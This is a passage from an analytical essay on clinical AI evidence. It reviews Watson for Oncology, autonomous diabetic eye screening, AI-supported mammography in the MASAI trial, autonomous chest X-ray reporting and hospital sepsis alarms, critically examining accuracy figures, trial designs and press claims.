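A better defence of Watson applies to hospitals without specialists, where the program only has to improve on the doctor who would otherwise decide alone. If specialists generally choose better treatments than that doctor does, a program that reliably reproduces their choices should help, even though it contributes nothing new. *A systematic review of concordance studies using Watson for Oncology* (Arriaga, Hekmat and colleagues, 2019) offers some support for this. It reports that Watson agreed more often with tumour boards than with individual clinicians, and attributes this to the boards' closer adherence to evidence and guidelines.

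This argument is sound where specialists' advice is known to be good and applies locally. It works less well for a hospital that can't buy the recommended drug, or whose patients differ from those in New York. It also depends on the non-specialist following the program when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, which a concordance study does not test.

### Changed decisions and survival

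McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues (2019), in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, tested whether Watson changed doctors' treatment choices. They worked at a cancer center in New Jersey, at IBM, and at Cota, a company whose data on earlier patients appeared beside Watson's advice. They wrote up the cases of 88 women with breast cancer. Three breast-cancer specialists and ten cancer doctors from other fields chose treatments for some of these cases, first without Watson and then with it.

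After seeing Watson's advice, the specialists changed 6.4% of their decisions and the non-specialists changed about 39%. The share of the non-specialists' treatment choices that Watson rated green or yellow rose from 75.5% to 95.3%. McNamara and colleagues conclude that the system improved the non-specialists' treatment decisions.

That conclusion goes too far, because the study used Watson's own ratings to define a good decision. It showed only that the non-specialists followed the advice. After seeing Watson's list, the specialists still chose a treatment outside its green and yellow options in 11.5% of cases, compared with 4.7% for the non-specialists, so the non-specialists may sometimes have given up a treatment that a specialist would have chosen. For one 85-year-old woman, all three specialists wanted chemotherapy and Watson recommended hormone treatment. A non-specialist who followed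 Watson there would have scored as making a good choice. The doctors also couldn't look things up as they would in a clinic, which probably made Watson seem more useful.

Two larger studies measured how often doctors changed their decisions for real patients. Oehring and colleagues cite a study of 1,977 breast-cancer patients in which doctors changed 5% of treatment decisions after seeing Watson's options. At Manipal, the tumour board changed 13.6% of its decisions in 1,000 patients with breast, lung or colorectal cancer, according to OncLive's *IBM Seeks Niche for Watson for Oncology*. Fierce Healthcare's *IBM Watson Health touts recent studies* attributes 30% of the changes to more personalized alternatives and 15% to new insights based on genetic and other patient data or growing clinical experience.

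A change in one decision out of seven would matter a great deal whether the new treatments were better or worse, and these figures do not show which they were.

The study by Tian and colleagues is unusual in reporting survival. The 128 stomach-cancer patients whose treatment matched Watson's options lived an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the 107 whose treatment did not. After adjusting for the stage of the cancer and two features of the tumour, the team put the death rate in the first group at about 37% of the rate in the second. (The abstract gives 31%, which is the figure before adjustment.)

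The study can't establish that departing from Watson's list caused that difference. Watson did not influence any of these treatments. Physicians entered the patients' details afterwards and grouped them by whether their treatment matched the list. The groups differed from the start, with 21% of the matching patients at an early stage (I or II) and 8% of the others. Adjusting for stage helps, but it can't remove differences the team did not measure, such as why a doctor had chosen an unusual treatment.

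The team's account of the drugs makes a causal explanation even less likely. About half of the non-matching patients received S-1 with oxaliplatin. Tian and colleagues describe this as a reasonable alternative to a combination that Watson did offer, with similar safety and effectiveness. If that is right, these patients' treatment can't explain any shorter survival among them. The study does not report their survival separately.

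The evidence did not include a randomised trial that measured survival, side effects and quality of life. None of the nine studies in the meta-analysis was randomised. Coiera wanted to know how many cases Watson would have to consider for one patient to benefit, for example by surviving. Nobody could estimate that number from the rates of agreement.

### The internal documents

In July 2018, STAT described slides that IBM had prepared in the summer of 2017. According to the slides, Watson for Oncology had produced "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations because it was trained on a small number of hypothetical patients devised by doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering instead of on real patients' records.

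The example that drew the most attention involved a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab, a drug that can cause severe, sometimes fatal, bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering told STAT it believed this recommendation came from a test of the system rather than a real patient's care. IBM replied that it had improved the product in response to client feedback and new evidence, and had released 11 software updates in the previous year.

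Training on invented cases can be reasonable, because they can cover combinations of illnesses that a hospital seldom sees, and specialists can still give good answers to them. McNamara and colleagues report that Watson's breast-cancer training used more than 550 test cases, and that specialists scored its answers and fed corrections back into the system. But an invented patient has only the complications its author thinks of, and someone writing a typical lung-cancer case may not think to add severe bleeding or tuberculosis.

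The Bangkok study includes a similar error involving a real patient with advanced lung cancer. Watson's green option again included bevacizumab, and the panel rejected it partly because of the risk of bleeding. The patient had already received the treatment the doctor chose, which did not include the drug. The example in the slides is therefore hard to dismiss as an oddity of testing, although two cases can't show how often such errors occurred.

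STAT did not report that any patient had been harmed. A plausible explanation is that, in the hospitals using Watson, a doctor who knew about the bleeding could reject the drug. The lack of reported harm is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence of safety. Cancer patients often die or suffer severe side effects even with the best treatment, so one harmful recommendation would be hard to spot without a comparison group.

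### Two famous claims

Watson for Oncology did not diagnose cancer, so studies of it can't support the claim, repeated in many articles about medical AI, that Watson diagnosed lung cancer correctly 90% of the time while doctors managed 50%. The British edition of Wired published the claim in February 2013 and attributed it to Samuel Nussbaum of WellPoint, an American health insurer and IBM's commercial partner in bringing Watson to medicine. The article did not describe the patients, the doctors or the reference standard, so readers can't assess the figures.

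The other claim, that Watson saved the life of a leukemia patient in Tokyo, comes from Japanese news reports of August 2016. The patient was a woman in her sixties at a University of Tokyo hospital. Her doctors had diagnosed one form of leukemia, but she was not recovering as they expected. They entered her genetic data into a version of Watson that compared it with millions of research papers, and within about ten minutes it pointed to a different form of the disease. The doctors changed her treatment, and she recovered well enough to go home.

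This case involved a real patient at a named hospital, and it may be a genuine success. But the system analyzed genetic data and was not Watson for Oncology, and it was her doctors who decided to change her treatment. One recovery also can't show what would have happened without the program. The doctors might have reached the same diagnosis a few weeks later, which may or may not have been soon enough. The reports also don't show how often the same system misled other doctors.

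### MD Anderson and the sale

The MD Anderson project had failed before the slides became public. It began in 2012 as a tool for advising on leukemia and later switched to lung cancer. Auditors from the University of Texas System, to which the hospital belongs, found that the hospital had bypassed its normal purchasing procedures. The tool never entered routine use, and it did not work with the new patient records system that the hospital adopted during the project.

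The auditors examined contracts and payments, though press reports often treated the audit as a verdict on Watson. In BioWorld's *Watson Health uses ASCO as springboard in oncology sector*, an IBM executive fairly said that the audit "was not an assessment of the technology". The article also reports almost 90% accuracy for the adviser and plans to publish the pilot's results. Without knowing what counted as a correct answer, readers can't judge that figure any better than the 93% from Manipal. The project shows that a hospital can spend years and tens of millions of dollars on a system without putting it into routine use, whether or not its advice is good.

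In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics business of Watson Health, its health-care division, to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The sale closed that summer, and the new owner named the company Merative. IBM did not disclose the price, which press reports put at more than $1 billion.

The date IBM withdrew Watson for Oncology itself is less certain. When IBM announced the sale, the products it named included a database of insurance claims, a drug reference and medical imaging software, but not Watson for Oncology. The sale is therefore not evidence that Watson for Oncology was still on the market in 2022, or that Merative took it over.

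## Image readers that replace a doctor: eye screening and mammography

Watson for Oncology learned which treatments the doctors at one hospital preferred. Programs that analyze medical images usually have a narrower task, such as detecting diabetic damage in an eye photograph, and developers can check them against firmer evidence than doctors' preferences, such as biopsy results. Some now do work that specialists used to do. In some American clinics no specialist looks at the eye photographs, and in a large Swedish trial of breast screening most mammograms went to one radiologist instead of two.

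### How a program learns to classify a scan

A digital scan is a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each point. Most current image programs process this grid with a convolutional neural network. The network passes small filters over the image, and each filter gives a high number where it meets a particular pattern, such as an edge or a small dark spot. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, so they respond to larger and more complex shapes. The last layer combines the results into a score.

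Developers set the filters by training the network, not by hand. They start with random values and feed in scans already labeled, for example, as "cancer" or "no cancer". A training procedure compares the network's scores with the labels and adjusts every value slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the filters respond to whatever patterns best separate the two labels. If the labels are wrong, the network learns those mistakes too. The developers then test the network on scans not used in training.

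The program gives each new scan a score and refers the patient if the score is above the decision threshold. The score does not have to be a probability. For example, the program in the Swedish trial rates mammograms from 1 to 10, and its makers set the scale so that about a tenth of mammograms get each score. A mammogram that scores 10 is among the most suspicious tenth, but most women with that score do not have cancer.

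### Diabetic eye screening without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors can treat this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, most successfully when they find it early. But fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, according to Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They tested IDx-DR, a program that lets a primary-care clinic do the examination. In April 2018 IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, became the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised for use without a clinician interpreting the image.

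A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye. The software checks within seconds whether they are sharp and show the right area, and the staff member retakes them if necessary. Separate detectors then search for signs of the disease, including bleeding, fatty deposits and tiny bulges in the blood vessels. The developers trained the detectors on more than a million small patches of retinal images. Another algorithm combines the detectors' outputs and reports whether the patient has "more than mild" retinopathy, a category that includes swelling at the center of the retina. If so, the patient should see an eye specialist.

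In 2017, ten American primary-care sites enrolled 900 adults in the trial, all with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. For the reference standard, certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional pictures with a different camera. Three expert readers in Wisconsin graded these pictures by majority vote without knowing the software's result. The test was demanding because the experts could see parts of the retina that were missing from the software's photographs.

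Both the software and the experts reached a result for 819 people:

| | More than mild disease | Mild or no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Cleared | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

Abràmoff and colleagues report a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. These differ slightly from the raw counts because they come from a statistical model, which also corrected the specificity for a change in recruitment. Partway through, the team began recruiting people with high blood sugar to find enough cases. Among the 500 people recruited in the ordinary way, 19% had the disease. At that rate, about 69% of flagged patients would have it.

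The software therefore cleared about one in eight people who had the disease. Most of those it missed had less dangerous forms. It flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form of retinopathy and 47 of the 51 whose sight was under threat. In earlier studies that used the same grading scale, eye doctors examining patients directly detected 33%, 34% or 73% of cases. Those doctors saw different patients, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the software's 87% detection rate is respectable.

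The software could not produce a result for 33 people because their photographs were too poor, even after repeated attempts and drops to widen the pupils. Ten of them had the disease. Counting those ten as misses would lower the sensitivity to 83%, although a clinic that referred everyone with unusable photographs would still catch them. Another 40 people had no complete grading from the experts. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

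An almost identical version had scored 97% on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the stricter reference standard, inexperienced operators and less narrowly selected patients. The program's maker paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software and held the results until the end.

The strongest evidence from live use is about attendance. In ACCESS, a randomised trial, an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye examination to 100%, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a 2026 paper. The same paper reports that EyeArt, a rival program, detected 95.7% of cases needing referral in 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England. The maker of IDx-DR says more than 1,000 clinics have the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

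Companies funded or helped write much of the newer accuracy research. Digital Diagnostics, which makes LumineticsCore, funded *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, a study of a handheld version. AEYE Health employees helped write *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), which covers three trials of the company's system. Attendance and accuracy both matter, but neither measures how much sight the software has saved.

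### Why this task could be delegated

The software makes one decision about one disease, using photographs taken in a standard way. If the photographs are inadequate, it reports that instead of giving a result. A positive result leads only to a referral, and a specialist examines the patient before any treatment starts. A false alarm therefore usually means an unnecessary appointment. That is a small harm compared with the benefit of catching the disease in time, so it makes sense to refer people even when the disease is not very likely.

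The software's decision is final only for the people it clears, and only until their next examination, which people with mild or no retinopathy should have a year later. For many patients the realistic alternative is no examination at all, and a program that finds 87% of cases is much better than that. The maker also accepts liability for the software by contract, which removes one reason for a clinic to refuse it.

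Software designed to detect only retinopathy can miss signs of other eye diseases. In the trial, the software cleared six people with an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and 13 with deposits or thinning that can be signs of macular degeneration. Both diseases can destroy sight. These people may not have needed treatment, but a specialist looking for retinopathy could have noticed the changes. A patient told that the eye test was clear may reasonably but wrongly assume that it checked for other eye diseases too.

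### Breast screening with one radiologist instead of two

European breast-screening programs normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. The MASAI trial in southwest Sweden tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need only one reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or reading assisted by Transpara, a commercial program (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

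In the AI group, Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. The 7.2% that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. The radiologists could see the score as they read. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were told to reveal only after looking at the images themselves. Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman for more tests, and referred difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues.

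| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, yet found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. The share of recalled women who had cancer rose from 25.5% to 30.5%.

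It is unclear which part of the procedure led radiologists to find the extra cancers. The software sorted the mammograms, marked suspicious areas, and gave radiologists risk scores before they read the images. Hernström and colleagues included the scores deliberately, hoping that radiologists would be more alert with high-risk images and less inclined to raise false alarms with low-risk ones. In two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, using AI in other ways raised detection by only 4% to 5%. Increases in ordinary screening programs fall between those results and Hernström's. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, in non-randomised comparisons, detection rose from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 screenings in a German study of 463,094 women, and from 7.0 to 8.2 in Denmark.

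The trial does not support letting the software recall women by itself. Recalling all 3,800 women in the AI group who scored 10 would have more than tripled the number of recalls. Over nine in ten of these women would have had no cancer found, even if they had included every woman in the AI group whose cancer was found. The software also gave a special warning for 655 mammograms, roughly the top 1%. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled 38.9% of them. Radiologists kept the rate of false alarms low by overruling the software, about 400 times for these women alone, and they can keep doing so only if they don't lose the skill.

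### Interval cancers and deaths

Finding more cancers is not always good for patients. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and women who have them removed undergo surgery, and perhaps radiation, without benefit. A detection count includes both these cancers and dangerous ones. Of the 53 additional invasive cancers in the AI group, 33 were grade I, the grade that looks least aggressive under a microscope. Hernström and colleagues emphasize more encouraging figures. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, 21 were of types with a poorer outlook, and the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase.

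An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. These cancers often cause symptoms and tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. If software finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should appear between screenings, but finding more harmless cancers would not change the number of interval cancers. That number is therefore a better measure than the number of cancers detected, and MASAI used it as its main outcome.

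Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women without AI and 1.55 with it, or 12% fewer (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, January 2026). The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.41). The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did so.

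Press coverage often went further. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a text supplied by The Lancet, presents the 12% reduction as established. It also lists fewer large interval cancers with AI (38 against 48) and fewer of aggressive types (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present them only as descriptive results. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, by a European expert panel, is more careful and calls the 12% reduction nonsignificant.

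The clearest improvement in the 2026 results was in sensitivity, the share of all known cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. It was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group (p = 0.031). Sensitivity has the same weakness as the detection count, because finding harmless cancers raises both. The 76 extra cancers found at screening would have raised sensitivity to 78.4% even if the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the other group, so about two-thirds of the gain doesn't depend on a fall in interval cancers.

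The totals are also hard to interpret. Random assignment should have given both groups roughly the same number of cancers, but after two years doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the difference may be chance. The rest must be cancers that would have been diagnosed later without AI, or never. The next screening round should help to show which, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group if the software mostly led to earlier diagnoses.

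No reader could prevent all interval cancers, since some are invisible or don't yet exist at the time of screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, by Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in only 31%. Newer software may not help much. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a later one on Norwegian mammograms. The later version gave its top score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening (93.5% against 87.1%), but both versions gave it to about 45% of the interval cancers.

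MASAI's two years of follow-up were too short to show whether AI prevents deaths, because women with early breast cancer rarely die so soon after diagnosis. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, described lower mortality only as a potential benefit in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), and noted that the trial had not evaluated long-term outcomes. The trial also used one AI program and one make of mammography machine in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists. There is good evidence that the method lets radiologists do little more than half the reading without a substantial rise in interval cancers, and the case for adopting it in a similar screening program rests on that rather than on lower mortality.

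### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI. ChestLink, a program from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It received European certification in March 2022. If the software rates an adult's X-ray as normal with high confidence, it writes and signs the report. All other X-rays go to a radiologist.

The conditions are fairly strict. Oxipit first runs the software on a hospital's past X-rays, sometimes a couple of years' worth, to estimate how many it could safely report. Sectra, the imaging company that bought Oxipit in April 2026, recommends the software on its product page, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, for departments that already use a semi-autonomous version. The certified software also can't be used on X-rays taken from front to back, according to *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading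 of chest radiographs*. Hospitals often take these of patients too ill to stand.

Researchers in Denmark tested the program on 1,529 X-rays from four hospitals, as the radiology news site AuntMinnie reports. Two chest radiologists provided the reference standard, and a third settled disagreements. According to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026), the program cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays and wrongly cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones. Its sensitivity was therefore 99.1%, while the hospitals' original radiology reports had identified only 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays.

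Those ten errors were 0.9% of the abnormal X-rays, but 7.7% of the 130 X-rays the software cleared. The second figure is the one that matters to a patient given an all-clear, and it is high because nearly three-quarters of the X-rays in the test were abnormal. If only 10% were abnormal and the software performed equally well, about 0.4% of its all-clears would be wrong. A hospital therefore needs to know its own mix of patients to judge how safe an automatic report is, which is a good reason for the analysis of past X-rays.

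Vasilev and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of such programs and concluded that they are ready for clinical practice. That seems too confident as a general conclusion. Only two of the studies followed X-rays as they came in, and the larger of those came from Vasilev's own group. An Indian system in the review sorted 99.8% of about a million X-rays without a radiologist, but it missed 1,011 of 3,033 abnormal ones. ChestLink misses far less, partly because it leaves most X-rays to radiologists.

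### The cost of a missed case

When eye screening misses a patient's disease, treatment usually starts later, and her sight may suffer. If she returns the following year, the software or a doctor has another chance to find the disease, but many patients don't return on schedule. Until she returns or her sight gets worse, nobody has reason to suspect a mistake. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that removing the clinician also removes a continual source of feedback about the software's errors.

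Keeping a radiologist on every mammogram was sensible partly because a missed breast cancer can kill. Misses are also easier to count, because a woman who finds a lump will probably see a doctor, and researchers can match the diagnosis in Sweden's cancer registry with her last screening. In this way, the MASAI team counted 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, although it couldn't tell from the count which of them an ideal reader would have caught.

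The consequences of missing an abnormality vary most with chest X-rays, because the abnormality may be an old scar or an early lung cancer. The doctor who ordered the X-ray knows the patient's symptoms and may question a normal report, but a small tumour that causes no symptoms could go unnoticed for months. Even then, the error would be discovered only if someone went back to the old image. Hospitals can have radiologists reread a random sample of the X-rays the software cleared, but the sample has to be large. If 0.4% of the all-clears were wrong, a check of 100 X-rays would find no errors about two times in three.

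## Sepsis alarms in hospitals

A sepsis alarm recalculates the risk of every patient in the hospital several times an hour, whereas an image program analyzes a picture once. Even a correct warning is of little use if it comes late.

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. One in three people who die in American hospitals has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But early signs such as a fast pulse also occur in many patients without sepsis. Karandeep Singh, a physician who studied the alarms at Michigan, says sepsis is often unclear while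 it is developing, even though it is certain in hindsight.

### How the alarm works

The best-known alarm comes from Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical-record software. The first version of its Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, used logistic regression. This method gives each item in a patient's record, such as a laboratory result or a prescription, a fixed weight and converts the weighted total into a score from 0 to 100. The software updates the score every 15 to 20 minutes, using any new data staff have entered. If the score reaches a threshold, the software alerts staff but orders nothing itself. It is decision support, meaning that staff decide whether to examine or treat the patient.

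In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test covering 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis. Of the flagged patients, 12% had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients, so an alert less than doubled the probability that a patient had it. Doctors had promptly given antibiotics to most of the sepsis patients the model flagged. It flagged only 183 patients whose antibiotics were late, or one in every 38 stays with an alert.

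Researchers often summarize such a model with its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team found 0.63.

Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic identified it from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of US government agencies. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

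### Alerts that came after the doctors had acted

The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the model's accuracy depended on such late information. The study examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital and calculated the accuracy three times, each time with an earlier cutoff.

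| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until doctors first acted on a possible sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The actions in the last row were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when organs lack oxygen. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the criteria. Alerts before the first such order were no use in predicting sepsis, since about 5% of flagged patients developed it, compared with 4.9% of all patients.

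The model's dependence on doctors explains only part of the drop, because records also contain less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a loss of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. The shortage of early data may therefore explain more than half of the decline in Epic's model, though the alert doesn't help doctors whatever the cause.

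In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations had published positive effects on patients. Dutta and colleagues describe one study in which the odds of dying from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced the alerts, but they give it little weight because it identified sepsis from billing codes. Staff who are looking harder for sepsis also record milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no more patients survive.

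### Moving a model between hospitals

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the first version of Epic's sepsis model and found an AUROC of 0.65. One of the studies covered nine hospitals, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72. Sepsis rates were 12% at the two hospitals with the worst results and 4% to 5% at the two with the best. The model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This is probably because very sick patients have abnormal pulses and blood counts with or without sepsis, which makes these signs less useful for detecting it.

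Hospitals also differ in what they measure and how they record it. Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022), in *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*, tried to use an American alarm at a hospital in Utrecht. They had problems with the kind of patient it covered, the data it needed and the definition of the outcome.

Epic's second version, released in 2022, addresses some of these problems. It combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems that had retrained it. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. With the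 threshold set to find 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The AUROC hardly fell when the team counted only scores from before doctors had acted, so the new version seems largely free of the old one's worst fault.

That result needs some caution because the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics. Staff could see the alerts, so an alert could have prompted the orders that made it count as correct. Reassuringly, Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates, and Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 when they ran a locally trained copy on 198,494 visits without showing anyone the scores. The AUROC did not fall when they left out scores from after the first antibiotics or blood culture, but it fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test.

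Half the alerts for real cases in that study came less than 3.4 hours before the onset of sepsis, which may be too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the onset time given by the same definition of sepsis. Clinicians may prescribe sooner on paper than on a ward, but the gap is large.

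Most of these accuracy figures also use only the highest score from each patient's stay, but staff receive alerts one at a time. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version both by stay and by individual prediction at three hospitals near Boston, without local retraining. Using the highest score from each stay, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and 6 false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

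### TREWS and the effect of a prompt response

Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed another alarm, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, credits its better results partly to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that at one hospital TREWS replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met fixed criteria. A clinician who gets a TREWS alert opens a page about the patient and records whether sepsis is present. Scientific American reports that about 2,000 staff used the system at five sites. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the patients whose alerts they evaluated.

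The main result concerns 6,877 patients with sepsis. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), or 18.7% lower in relative terms, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. These figures imply that about 14% of patients died instead of 18%. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a difference of 4.5 points among patients the system also marked as high risk.

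The study compared patients whose TREWS alerts were confirmed quickly with patients whose alerts were confirmed more slowly. It did not compare patients with and without TREWS, although the commentary presents it as a trial that showed reduced mortality. Patients were not randomly assigned to a quick or slow response. A quick response is more likely on a well-staffed ward, where patients may do better anyway, and for a patient whose sepsis is easy to recognize. The adjustment may not have removed all of these differences. Several of the researchers also had financial ties to Bayesian Health, a company that sells the technology.

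### Randomised evidence

The strongest evidence that alerts save lives comes from a much simpler system. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The software first ran on every ward without sending alerts. Every two months, five more wards began to receive them, in random order. The alert fired when a patient had two of three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. According to NEJM Journal Watch, it went to the patient's nurse and doctor, who were trained to respond and had to acknowledge it.

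In a trial of 60,055 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* also reports that staff were 30% more likely to test lactate within 12 hours of an alert and about twice as likely to order fluids. The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and wards had the alerts mostly in the later months. The result therefore depends on how well the analysis allowed for other changes over time, including the pandemic.

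This is good evidence for reminding trained staff to check on a deteriorating patient, but it does little to show that a hospital needs machine learning, since a nurse could apply the same rule in her head. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial of a machine-learning alert at one center in Thailand. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% without it. Faster treatment could plausibly reduce deaths, but these figures measure only how quickly patients were treated.

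### Choosing the threshold

Each false alert takes a nurse or doctor away from another patient and may lead to unnecessary antibiotics. After enough false alerts, staff stop responding, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, according to the 2026 commentary.

Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals silence repeat alerts for several hours, but this can also suppress an important alert. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the hour-by-hour AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They think early false alarms blocked later alerts that were closer to the onset of sepsis.

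The alternative is a higher threshold, which misses more cases. The results from Dutta and colleagues allow a rough calculation of the exchange over their study period of five and a half months:

| | Score of 9 | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 82% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 11% | 20% |
| Visits flagged | 42,100 | 17,500 |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 1,000 | 2,300 |

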